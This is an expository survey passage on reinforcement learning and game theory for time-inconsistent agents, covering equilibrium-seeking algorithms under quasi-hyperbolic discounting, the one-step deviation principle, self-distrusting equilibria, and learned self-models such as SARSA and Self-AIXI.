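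Lesmana and Pun give two further reasons to look for equilibria instead of a committed plan. In an uncertain environment, a plan fixed at the start can turn out to be badly suited to later events, particularly over a long horizon, so someone who delegates decisions to a learning agent may want it to be able to revise its plan. They also argue that for many kinds of inconsistency, nobody has a general and efficient way to compute the committed plan. Eshwar's result removes this second objection for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and the committed plan is still useful for measuring how much the agent loses when it can't commit.

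### The first algorithms that look for equilibria

Some early algorithms imitated sophisticated agents without any proof that they reached an equilibrium. Lesmana and Pun describe one such algorithm, from 2016 work by Evans and colleagues, which first learned committed plans under hyperbolic discounting and then added sophistication by a rule of thumb.

Lesmana and Pun study problems with a last step. Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, updates the policy one date at a time, starting with the last. At each date, it evaluates the actions assuming the agent will later follow the choices it has just revised. If the evaluation is exact, one pass through the dates amounts to backward induction.

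They redefine a "better" policy to match. A change at some date counts as an improvement if it benefits the self at that date, given what the later selves will do. Later dates take priority, so earlier dates matter only when the later ones are tied. The algorithm's policy never gets worse by this standard, even though its value to the first self may fall.

Evaluation takes the most computation. Today's value follows directly from tomorrow's when the weights are consistent, but not under the goals that Lesmana and Pun consider, in which rewards can depend on the date and state of the self evaluating them. Their algorithm therefore keeps separate forecasts for each evaluating date and state, and uses them to correct tomorrow's value before today's self relies on it. Exact computation soon becomes impractical, so they also derive versions that learn from samples, and they test these on a mean-variance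 investment problem.

In *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022) studied problems with no last step. They examined what ordinary policy iteration achieves when the target is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They then proposed a method called backward Q-learning for non-exponential discounting and tried it in two gridworlds, small test problems in which an agent moves between squares.

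In *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first algorithm that can learn a Markov equilibrium from sampled experience under this kind of discounting. They use an example from Jaśkiewicz and Nowak. In state 1, the agent can either move to state 2 for certain with no reward, or get a reward of 2 and move to state 2 with probability one half. State 2 gives a reward of 17 and sends the agent back to state 1. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. If the agent expects always to make the certain move, taking the 2 today is worth 19.0 and the certain move 18.9. If it expects always to take the 2, the certain move is slightly better. Plain policy iteration would therefore alternate between the two options, as it does with the chore. The agent is in equilibrium if it chooses each option half the time, which makes both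 worth 18.

The algorithm keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action, and a policy that favours the actions with higher estimates. After a reward r in the present state, it samples the next reward r′ and the estimate Q′ for the action taken there, and moves Q towards

r + δ·Q′ − (1 − β)·δ·r′.

The last term corrects for the difference between today's self and tomorrow's. Tomorrow's self gives r′ full weight, so r′ has weight δ in δ·Q′, but today's self gives it a weight of only βδ. The later rewards already have the right weights.

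The other ingredient is that the value estimates change much more slowly than the policy, so the policy effectively always picks the action with the highest current estimate. In the two-state example, the estimates drift towards the values of one policy until the two actions tie. Past that point, the policy switches and the estimates drift back. As a result, they stay at the tie, where the policy is the equal mixture.

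Eshwar and colleagues prove that the estimates stay bounded and that if the algorithm converges to a single point, that point is an equilibrium. They do not prove that it converges. In a conference abstract with the same title, Eshwar, Roy and Thoppe say only that they have evidence that the algorithm approaches sets that its idealised motion never leaves. Every equilibrium is such a set, but there may be others.

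The main test uses a shop that can hold at most two items. Each item costs 500 to buy and sells for 900, and an unsold item costs 50 a day to store. Daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The manager has β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. Over repeated runs, the algorithm found three equilibria, worth about 1,041, 1,053 and 1,064 to a manager who starts the day with an empty shelf.

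The shop has a continuum of equilibria. Stocking up to two items instead of one costs 500 more and has the same consequences whether the manager starts with no items or one, so a manager who is indifferent in one case is also indifferent in the other. Let p be the probability of stocking up to two from an empty shelf and q the probability of doing so from one item. With the shop's numbers, the manager is indifferent whenever 2p + q is about 1.41. The three equilibria are the two ends of this line and a point near the middle. All selves do best at the end where q is 0, so every other equilibrium on the line is an expectation trap. The trap is mild, since the worst equilibrium is about 2% below the best.

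For comparison, Eshwar and colleagues ran a conventional policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy to raise its value at the start. It learned to keep the shelf full, which is worth 1,228 starting from an empty shelf. But a manager who expected to keep the shelf full in future could get 1,235.5 by buying only one item today. A manager who gave in to this temptation every day would get about 830, less than in any of the equilibria. Equilibrium behaviour yields about 13% less than committing to a full shelf, but it avoids the much larger loss from failing to stick to that plan.

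### Making the update smooth

Policy iteration swings between extremes in these examples because a tiny change in the prediction can switch the agent's best response from acting with probability 1 to waiting with probability 1. The small entropy bonus used in the existence proofs makes the best response change continuously, and most of the recent algorithms rely on this bonus.

Suppose the agent's goal includes λ times the entropy of its choice, where λ is a positive number often called the temperature. The best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to

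exp(score / λ),

where the score is the action's immediate reward plus its predicted continuation value. Mathematicians call this a Gibbs policy. With λ = 0.1 and two actions, a gap of 0.1 between the scores gives the better action odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 1 gives it odds of about 22,000 to 1. As λ shrinks, the agent comes close to always choosing the best action. In reinforcement learning the randomness has a further use, since an agent that sometimes tries inferior-looking actions can discover that it has misjudged them.

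The response is now continuous, but it can still be steep. Cao and Wang prove that if no action's score changes by more than z, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most z/λ. When λ is small, this bound allows a very small change in the prediction to produce a large change in behaviour.

### One equilibrium that the iteration misses

Cao and Wang use this to build an example with two states. At each step in the first state, the agent chooses a probability a of moving to the second and incurs a cost of 2 + 4a. The second state has no cost, and the agent stays there forever. The weight on a cost k steps ahead is the average of 0.99^k and 0.01^k, which gives 1 for the present, 0.5 for the next step, then 0.490, 0.485 and so on. These weights are almost the same as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99.

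Let x be the value today of still being in the costly state at the next step, given what the agent expects to do there. Compared with staying, leaving for certain lowers the immediate reward by 4 but avoids x. So the agent wants to leave if x is below −4 and to stay if it is above.

Without the entropy bonus, if the agent expects to leave at the next step, it will lose 6 then, and x is −3. Losing 4 now to avoid a loss of 3 isn't worthwhile, so it stays. If it expects to stay forever, x is −2·(0.5 + 0.490 + 0.485 + …), or about −99. Losing 4 now to avoid that is well worthwhile, so it leaves. Each round of policy iteration therefore produces the opposite of the choice the agent expected to make.

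Cao and Wang add the bonus with λ = 0.01, which makes the update smooth, and start from x = 0. The next two values are about −81.7 and −3.04, and the iteration then alternates between values near −51 and −3. The lower value is now −51 instead of −99 because the agent's choices are slightly random. Even when it strongly prefers to stay, it leaves with a probability of about 1% per step, so it doesn't expect to stay forever. Cao and Wang prove that the alternation is stable. If the value starts slightly off the cycle, two more rounds shrink the discrepancy to less than 0.3% of its original size.

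An equilibrium exists between these extremes, and Cao and Wang show that it is the only one. At x ≈ −3.998 the agent is almost indifferent and leaves with an average probability of slightly under one half at each step, which in turn produces that same value of x. But the iteration can't stay there, because a small error in x near the equilibrium produces an error more than ten times as large in the opposite direction. If the agent slightly overestimates its chance of leaving later, it becomes much less willing to leave now, and the next round starts from an estimate that is far too low.

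The plan alternates from one round of planning to the next, so an agent that waits for it to settle before acting would never act. If the agent instead stops after a fixed number of rounds, its policy depends on whether that number is odd or even, and its later selves would not want to follow either policy if they predicted it correctly.

### Existence, uniqueness and being reached

With consistent weights, an optimal policy exists, its value is unique, and policy iteration reaches it. With inconsistent weights, each of these properties can fail. The chore has no deterministic equilibrium in which the agent follows the same rule every day. The streak has two stable equilibria. The problem of leaving the costly state has exactly one equilibrium, but policy iteration does not converge to it.

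The last two cases differ because the streak is reinforcing, while leaving the costly state is offsetting. For the streak, policy iteration settles after one round, on the good equilibrium if the starting prediction is above 5/9 and on the trap if it is below. For leaving the costly state, the starting prediction matters little because each round reverses it.

Whether learning reaches an equilibrium also depends on how fast the agent updates. In the costly state, suppose the agent moves its estimate of x only one twentieth of the way towards the newly computed value in each round. Under Cao and Wang's formula, an estimate that starts at 0 moves to about −4.09, −4.04 and −4.00, and eventually settles at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, a full update multiplies the error by about −33. A one-twentieth update multiplies it by 0.95 − 33/20, or about −0.7, so the error shrinks in every round.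 The slowly changing value estimates in the algorithm of Eshwar and colleagues stabilize learning in the same way.

When a pattern is reinforcing, smaller updates do not change which equilibrium the agent reaches. If the agent predicts that it will keep the streak with probability 0.6, a one-twentieth update raises the prediction to 0.62. If it starts from 0.5, the update lowers the prediction to 0.475. In both cases the prediction moves away from 5/9 in the same direction as it would with larger updates, but more slowly. So a slow learner may find an equilibrium that a fast one overshoots, but learning slowly will not keep it out of an expectation trap.

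### Convergence proofs from 2026

Several recent results give conditions under which policy iteration with an entropy bonus converges. The usual proof does not apply in any of these cases, because it relies on each round improving the policy, which no longer holds.

In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) study continuous-time problems with a fixed end date. The agent controls the average direction in which the state moves but not the amount of noise. The model allows for non-exponential discounting, mean-variance goals and rewards that depend on the date or state of the self evaluating them.

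They point out a difficulty besides the failure of improvement. With consistent weights, the best achievable value is well defined before any computation begins, so one can measure how far each round is from it. An equilibrium value depends on an equilibrium policy, and at the start nobody knows what that policy is or whether one exists. Huang and colleagues therefore compare each round with the next. They prove that the differences in value between successive rounds shrink exponentially, so the values must approach a limit, and then show that the limit is the value of an equilibrium policy. This also proves that the equation describing the equilibrium has exactly one smooth solution.

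The starting point can be any sufficiently smooth guess. The paper identifies only one earlier convergence result, by Dai and colleagues. That result covered mean-variance investment and required a starting point close to the equilibrium, so one would already have to know the equilibrium.

Convergence can depend on whether the problem has an end date. In a problem with a finite number of steps, the last self's best choice doesn't depend on any prediction, so it is correct after one round. The choice before it is then correct after two rounds, and a problem with 100 steps settles after at most 100 rounds, provided that each self has a single best response. In continuous time there is no last step to start from, so the proof needs estimates of how fast errors can grow over short intervals. Without an end date there is no final choice to work back from, and Cao and Wang offer their two-state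 example as proof that convergence can then fail.

Their own positive result replaces the end date with strong discounting. The discount weights must be an average of exponential ones, none of which declines more slowly than ρ^k for some ρ below 1. Wherever the agent is on the infinite list of states, its next state must on average lie within a fixed range, and its present action must have a limited effect on its total reward. Each round then multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by at most

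θ = ρ·C₁ / (λ·(1 − ρ·C₀)),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the problem but not on ρ. If θ is below 1, and ρ·C₀ is below 1 as well, policy iteration converges exponentially. Their uniqueness result, mentioned earlier, rests on the same condition. It holds when ρ is small, meaning that the agent cares little about anything beyond the next few steps.

What a user wants is an equilibrium of the original problem, which has no bonus for randomness. Cao and Wang bound how much any self could gain by a one-step deviation from the policy that the algorithm has reached after n rounds. If the agent's scores also change smoothly with its actions, the gain is at most a weight that depends on the state times

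C·[λ·(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1)·D],

where D is the distance between the starting guess and the equilibrium. The first term is the price of the entropy bonus, and it shrinks with λ. The second is the error from stopping after n rounds, and it shrinks with n. Cao and Wang describe this as the first explicit guarantee of its kind for policy iteration under time inconsistency.

A smaller λ reduces the first term but increases the second, because it makes θ larger. For given discounting, θ stays below 1 only if λ is above ρ·C₁/(1 − ρ·C₀). More rounds can remove the second term but not the first, so the bound stays above zero unless the discounting also gets stronger. For a patient agent, the bound may require so large a bonus that the policy is mostly random, or it may not apply at all.

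The conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. Cao and Wang illustrate convergence with six states, λ = 2.5 and weights that average 0.85^k and 0.10^k. The change from one round to the next falls by a roughly constant factor, as the theorem predicts under strong discounting. The theory doesn't yet establish where convergence stops between this example and the one with 0.99^k.

Wang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without the bonus exists by taking a limit of equilibria as the bonus shrinks to zero. They see this as a justification for using a low temperature in learning algorithms. But the proof doesn't show that an algorithm will find those equilibria, and a low temperature makes the update steep, which is what made the two-state example alternate.

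Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, avoid the bonus. They object that random policies are hard to sample from when time and actions are continuous, and that the convergence results for a vanishing bonus exclude many financial problems, in which the investor's choices affect the portfolio's risk as well as its average return. Their algorithm learns a deterministic policy from observed outcomes, without a model of how the state changes.

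The algorithm turns the game into a series of ordinary control problems. It first fixes a set of auxiliary functions that describe how future outcomes look to each evaluating self. This makes the problem time-consistent, with a modified reward, so a policy-gradient method can improve the policy in the usual way. The algorithm then recomputes the auxiliary functions for the new policy and repeats. At an equilibrium, the functions and the policy are consistent with each other.

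Guo and colleagues prove that the inner computation of the auxiliary functions converges for a given policy. The proof doesn't cover the outer loop between policy and functions, where an offsetting pattern could cause alternation. The evidence that the whole algorithm works comes from two investment problems. In the first, a mean-variance problem, the learned policy was close to the known equilibrium after 10,000 episodes, and the algorithm was faster, more accurate and more stable than one that used random policies. In the second, tracking a target under non-exponential discounting, the learned policy also closely matched the theoretical solution.

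Theorists had already solved both problems at least in part, and Guo and colleagues used that knowledge to choose the form of the functions that the algorithm learned. The tests are therefore a good check on accuracy but a weak guide to how the algorithm would perform on unsolved problems. On the tracking problem, the learned policies varied noticeably more from run to run under non-exponential discounting than under exponential discounting.

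## Can an agent with consistent preferences be trapped too?

The expectation traps described so far depend on selves that disagree about how much the present matters compared with the future. If every self applies the same exponential discounting and correctly predicts the others, the agent normally can't fall into such a trap. Under the one-step (or one-shot) deviation principle, whenever another policy would do better, changing some single action is already an improvement, so the agent never has to change several actions at once to escape. The principle holds only under certain conditions, and an agent with stable preferences can be trapped when one of them fails.

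### Why a single change is enough

The principle applies to an agent that discounts exponentially, gets rewards within fixed limits, remembers its whole history, and correctly predicts what it would do after every possible history. If no one-step deviation improves its policy after any history, then no other policy does better, however many actions it changes.

Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the result to work by David Blackwell in 1965 and proves it from two assumptions, consistency and continuity. Consistency means that if one course of events is at least as good as another, it is still at least as good when the agent compares them from the point where they diverge. Continuity means that two courses of events that agree for long enough have almost the same value. Problems with finitely many steps and payoffs at the end satisfy both assumptions. In endless problems,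 exponential discounting guarantees consistency, and Dall'Ara notes that discounting and bounded rewards together guarantee continuity.

*Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) gives the proof in stages. Suppose no one-step deviation improves a policy π, but another policy σ is worth 0.1 more from today. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the discount factor δ be 0.9. The rewards after the first 44 steps are worth less than 0.1 in total today, so the agent would still gain by following σ for 44 steps and then returning to π. A finite number of changes is therefore enough to improve on π.

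At the last of those 44 steps, the agent deviates from π once and then follows it, and no such deviation is an improvement. The agent can therefore take π's action at that step instead without any loss to the self at that step. Earlier selves share its preferences, so today's self loses nothing either. The same reasoning applies to the 43rd step, then the 42nd, and so on until the agent follows π at every step. Today's self has lost nothing by switching from σ to π, which contradicts the assumption that σ was better. That assumption must have been false.

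With present bias, the proof fails at the step from the later self to the earlier one. In the streak example, an agent that expects to break the streak gets 0.5 by breaking it today. It would get about 0.553 by keeping the streak for three days and breaking it on the fourth, so the three changes together are an improvement. But on day 3 the agent would rather break the streak at once, which is then worth 0.5 to it, than wait until day 4, which is worth 0.425. For the self on day 1, breaking the streak on day 3 lowers the plan's value from about 0.553 to about 0.493, less than the 0.5 it gets by breaking the streak today.

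The Bellman equation, the central equation of dynamic programming, leads to the same result. Let V(s) be the best value that an exponential discounter can get from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + δ·E[V(s′)] }.

If no one-step deviation improves a policy, the policy's value satisfies this equation, because its action in each state achieves the maximum. The equation has only one bounded solution. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. If tomorrow's values differ by at most D, today's differ by at most δ·D. So D is no larger than δ·D, which is possible only if D is 0.

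This argument doesn't work for a present-biased agent, which chooses its action with the extra factor β but evaluates its policy with δ alone. The policy's value therefore need not satisfy the Bellman equation.

For a consistent agent, the Bellman equation also limits the harm from small mistakes. If no one-step deviation gains more than ε, the policy falls short of the best one by at most ε/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. A more patient agent can therefore lose more through many small errors. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when δ is 0.9, but 10 when δ is 0.999.

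A consistent agent can still have several equilibria, but they are all equally good. If two routes to work are equally good, the agent may expect to take either one and be right. Every self is indifferent between them, so it makes no difference which prediction the agent starts with. With present bias, one self can be indifferent between two options while another prefers one of them, as in Krusell and Smith's staircase saving rules.

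### When the far future never fades

Without discounting, an improvement may require infinitely many changes. Suppose an agent gets a total payoff of 1 if it works in every period forever, and 0 if it ever misses one. If its policy is never to work, working only today still earns 0, and so does working for a million periods and then stopping. Changing the choice in any single period doesn't help, whatever the history, so "never work" is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. "Always work" is another, and it earns 1. The agent's selves all have the same preferences and predict one another correctly, but they can still get stuck at 0.

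The proof fails here because the better policy loses all its value if the agent cuts it short. Working forever is worth 1, but working for N periods and then stopping is worth 0, however large N is. In this example, missing a single period reduces the payoff to 0, but the proof can fail without that feature. *An Infinite Extensive Form* (Ray, 2006) describes a person who repeatedly chooses between a and b and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. No finite run of mistakes lowers her payoff, but "always choose b" still passes the one-step test.

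*Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) describes a game for two players with identical payoffs, who could also be two sets of selves of one agent. The players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If player 1 stops at an odd-numbered step t, both get −1/t. If player 2 stops at an even-numbered step t, both get 1/t. If nobody ever stops, both get 1. Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops. The game then ends at step 2, and each player gets 1/2. Continuing only at step 2 would delay the end until step 4, when each would get 1/4, but if player 2 always continued, both would get 1.

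The one-step test fails here because the payoff jumps upwards at infinity. Stopping very late is worth almost nothing, while never stopping is worth 1. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the test is sufficient if there are no such upward jumps, a condition called lower semi-continuity. They credit Blair with showing in 1984 that single-person decision problems also need such a condition.

A downward jump causes a different problem. The earlier agent can take one reward from the series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If it doesn't discount, it would always gain by waiting for a later reward than the one it plans to take, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. Every policy fails the one-step test at some point, so there is no trap, but there is also no equilibrium and no best policy.

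Exponential discounting doesn't rule out traps if rewards and penalties can grow without limit. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.5 belongs to a scheme that gives it 0.1 a year. The fee for leaving is 1 in the first year and triples every year. If the agent expects to leave next year, staying now is worth 0.1 − 0.5·3 = −1.4, while leaving now is worth −1. So it leaves now, and in any later year it would also leave if it expected to leave the year after. If it expected never to leave, it would stay and get 0.1 a year forever, which is worth 0.2 today. Leaving at once is therefore an expectation trap, even though the agent discounts exponentially and predicts its own choices correctly.

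### Threats against oneself

Suppose the agent in the work example could earn its reward by working for 100 periods in a row. "Never work" would then fail the one-step test, because after 99 periods of work, one more would earn the reward. But if the agent wrongly believes that it would give up after 99 periods, it may never start, and then it will never reach the point where experience could contradict that belief.

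*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines agents that don't trust their future selves. In its informal example, Dean stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early. The post contrasts him with Charlie, who stays up because she would feel guilty about going to bed after an unproductive day. None of her selves will give up one evening to break the cycle. Distrust alone is enough to trap Dean, but Charlie's case needs something like present bias, because the one-step deviation principle would rule out her cycle if her preferences were consistent and her predictions correct.

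In the post's formal model, the agent faces the same finite list of options at every step. Each option has a fixed utility, and the agent discounts exponentially. A temporal instance is the agent at one step, modelled as a rule that turns the history so far into a choice. Each instance also has beliefs about its successors' rules. The agent is "locally rational" if every instance maximises the discounted total utility given those beliefs. This condition has to hold only on the history that the agent actually produces.

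The post then describes an agent whose instances all keep to a mediocre routine, because each correctly believes that its successors would punish any departure forever. To illustrate, suppose the options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and δ = 0.9. The agent chooses 1 as long as it has always done so, and chooses 0 forever after any departure. Keeping to the routine is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Choosing 2 today is worth only 2, because every later choice will be 0. So the agent keeps choosing 1, although choosing 2 every time would be worth 20.

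The threat isn't credible. The self that acts just after a departure is supposed to choose 0, but its successors will choose 0 whatever it does, so it gains 2 by choosing 2 instead. The policy is therefore not subgame-perfect. It is still a Nash equilibrium among the selves, because none of them gains by deviating as long as the routine holds.

Adding threats against selves that refuse to punish doesn't help. Take any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and let m be the lowest value a self gets after any history (strictly, the greatest lower bound on those values). Any self can choose 2 today, and what follows will be worth at least m tomorrow, so every self must get at least 2 + 0.9·m. Then m itself must be at least 2 + 0.9·m, which means m is at least 20. But 20 is also the most any self can get, so every self must choose 2 after every history.

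The same threat can be credible between players with different interests. In the version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Manea uses, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, each player compares getting 1 forever with getting 2 once and 0 afterwards, as in the self-distrust example. But a player who expects the other to defect gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so it is willing to carry out the punishment, whereas a self that punishes an earlier self gives up 2 and gets nothing in return.

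Whether the distrustful agent is mistaken depends on what its later selves would do. If they would choose 0 after a departure, the present self predicts them correctly and is right not to depart. The later selves are then at fault, because they don't choose what is best for them. If they would choose 2, the prediction is false, and a single departure would expose the error, but the agent never departs and so never finds out.

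The post's author also asks whether later instances would carry out eternal punishment if an earlier one called their bluff. The author acknowledges that game theorists use subgame perfection to exclude empty threats, but considers it flawed. The agent might fix its whole policy at the start, as in some versions of updateless decision theory, which evaluates policies as if the agent had not yet learned anything. It could then fix its threats too, so there would be no reason to exclude them. Alternatively, the agent might reconsider when someone calls its bluff. The author replies that real people often do carry out costly punishments, citing vengefulness, the rejection of outsiders and prison systems. The author therefore wants an equilibrium concept that allows some self-destructive patterns, with the agent's identity determining which threats it can credibly make.

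The reply gives a good reason not to assume that a threat is empty whenever carrying it out would harm the agent who made it. It explains less convincingly how an agent would come to threaten itself. A vengeful disposition can benefit an agent because it deters other people, whose goals differ from the agent's. In the example, all the selves have the same goal, and the threat deters them from choosing the option they all prefer. An agent that could fix its whole policy at the start would choose 2 at every step. The punishing disposition would need some other origin, such as habits the agent acquired in different circumstances. The author concedes that the agent in the formal example is "obtusely dumb".

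### Conditions that remove the guarantee

An agent's beliefs also have to fit together over time. When players can't observe everything, the one-step test catches every improvement if and only if their beliefs meet a condition called updating consistency, as Perea y Monsuwé (2002) proves in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*. Roughly, a player's later beliefs must follow from its earlier ones and what it has since observed. An agent that changed its probabilities for no reason would disagree with its earlier selves, much as a present-biased agent does.

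Forgetting removes the guarantee because a later self can't respond to a change it doesn't remember. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove that finite games with forgetful players always have a kind of equilibrium that treats each player as several selves. But such an equilibrium may be worse than another in the same game.

| Condition | Why the one-step test is no longer enough | Example |
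|---|---|---|
| Preferences change over time | A change that helps a later self can hurt an earlier one. | An agent breaks its streak today because it expects to break it tomorrow. |
| The agent wrongly predicts itself after histories that never occur | A good change looks bad because the agent misjudges what it would do next. | An agent keeps choosing 1 instead of 2 because it fears a punishment that it would not carry out. |
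| The agent forgets its earlier actions | Two actions may have to change together. | An agent hides a key in one of two drawers and later forgets which. It gets 1 for hiding and looking on the left, 2 for doing both on the right, and 0 for a mismatch. "Always left" survives any single change. |
| The environment reacts to predictions of the agent's policy | A change in a later action can alter earlier rewards. | A lender offers a loan worth 3 only if it correctly predicts that the agent will repay it, at a cost of 1. Once the agent has the loan, repaying gains it nothing. "Never repay" passes the test but earns 0, while a policy of repaying earns 2. |
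| Distant rewards never fade, or grow too fast | The improvement may require infinitely many changes. | An agent never works because only working forever would earn the reward. |

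## What happens when the agent has to learn what it will do?

An agent that learns about itself by observation sees only the choices it faces, so it can easily mispredict what it would do in other situations. These mistakes can trap it even if its preferences are consistent.

### Learning from one's own slips

The simplest learned self-model is a by-product of an algorithm called SARSA. The name lists what the algorithm uses in each update: the state, action, reward, next state and next action. SARSA keeps the same kind of value estimates, Q(s, a), as Q-learning. After a reward r and a move to state s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

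SARSA: r + δ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning: r + δ·max Q(s′, b), where the maximum is over all next actions b

Q-learning estimates an action's value assuming the agent behaves optimally afterwards, while SARSA assumes the agent keeps behaving as it does now, including its mistakes.

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows the difference on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. On one step in ten, the agent explores by picking a direction at random. Q-learning learns the shortest path, 13 steps along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer path farther from the cliff.

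The path along the edge crosses ten squares where a step down is a fall. On each one the agent steps down by accident 2.5% of the time, so it falls on about 22% of its crossings, which lowers its reward by an average of about 22 per crossing. Walking one row higher adds only two steps. While both agents keep exploring, the SARSA agent therefore earns more, even though Q-learning has found the path that would be best for an agent that never slipped.

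SARSA's self-model is accurate as long as exploration continues. If the designer suddenly switches exploration off, the agent stops slipping and the edge becomes the best path. But its estimates for the edge still reflect the old falls, and it avoids the edge, so it gets no new experience to correct them. If the designer reduces exploration gradually instead, the agent has time to revise its estimates, and both methods end up on the shortest path.

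### A prediction that the agent never tests

On the grid, an agent with an outdated self-model wastes only a few steps per crossing, but the loss can be much larger in other settings. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a reward of 0.5 and a route with a reward of 1 if its second move is right and 0 otherwise. If it predicts that it would make the right second move with probability p, it expects a reward of p from the route, so it takes the safe option when p is below 0.5. If it took the route, it would always make the right second move, because by then that move clearly has the higher reward. The agent therefore misses half the available reward every time, and it never sees evidence against its prediction because it never takes the route.

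More experience of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the agent starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on two hypotheses about itself. Under both, it takes the safe option, but if it were ever on the route, it would make the right move under the first and the wrong one under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The safe option is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the weights are still 0.3 and 0.7 after a million rounds. The agent still values the route at 0.3, even though the first hypothesis is true and the agent has predicted all its actual behaviour perfectly.

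Game theorists call this kind of stable state a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent's beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about what it would observe if it chose differently. By contrast, an agent that expected to break its streak was right about what its later selves would do.

### An ideal agent that predicts itself

Catt and colleagues (2023) built a learned self-model into a theoretical agent called Self-AIXI, a variant of Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner, AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and searches all possible courses of action for the best plan. No computer could carry out this search, and Self-AIXI replaces it with a prediction of its own behaviour.

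The self-model is a weighted mixture of policies. After a history h, it predicts action a with probability

ζ(a | h) = sum over policies π of ω(π | h)·π(a | h),

where ω(π | h) is the weight the agent gives to the hypothesis that it follows π. Each time it acts, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule. A second mixture, ξ, predicts the environment. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming that ζ will choose all its later actions. This is one step of policy iteration, with the self-model in place of the current policy.

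To evaluate an action, the agent predicts what would follow, and it can do this with or without first updating its self-model as if it had already taken the action. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one formula in the original paper omits this update, although the rest of the paper seems to need it.

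Whether the agent gets stuck can depend on the update. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.4 to being bold, meaning that it takes the route 90% of the time and then makes the right move. It gives weight 0.6 to being timid, meaning that it takes the safe option 90% of the time and would make the wrong move on the route. Without the update, the route is worth 0.4, so the agent takes the safe option. After seeing itself take the safe option, it lowers the weight on being bold to about 0.07 and becomes more confident that it would make the wrong move on the route. With the update, taking the route would raise the weight on being bold to about 0.86, so the agent takes it. The update makes no difference if the hypotheses agree about the first move, as they did in the previous example.

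An agent that assumed it would follow its best plan would avoid this problem, but it couldn't learn that it can't always trust itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions and doesn't predict them, so it would keep going back into such a room, intending to behave properly this time. A self-predicting agent could learn to stay out. If radiation would make the robot fail 60% of the time, it is correct to value the room at 0.4 and wise to choose a safe alternative worth 0.5. But if the robot would in fact work perfectly there, the same estimate would keep it out for no reason.

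### Can a self-model include the agent that uses it?

Self-AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict its own actions only if its self-model has a grain of truth, meaning that the model assigns positive weight to the policy the agent follows. The term comes from Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 work on players who learn to predict one another.

The condition is hard to meet with a rich set of policies. Suppose the self-model includes every policy that a computer program can carry out. To choose an action, the agent has to compare values under a mixture of all these policies, and in general no program can do that exactly. The agent's own policy is therefore missing from the set. Adding it by hand changes the mixture, which changes the values. This may change the agent's policy, so the added policy may no longer be the one the agent follows.

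A related problem affects agents that predict their actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that does this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. According to Wyeth's summary, some action sequences would prevent the agent from learning to predict even its observations, but it is unknown whether the agent would ever choose them.

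Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the output of any program, including programs that use the same device. Each query has the form "Does this program output 1 with probability above q?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If it is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers make consistent self-prediction possible. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The chore had the same kind of solution, an equilibrium in which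 the agent randomised.

If a program does whatever the oracle predicts it will do, the oracle can consistently answer always yes, always no, or yes half the time, much as the streak has three equilibria. A reflective oracle therefore guarantees the agent a consistent self-prediction, but not necessarily the best one. Which prediction the agent gets depends on which oracle it uses.

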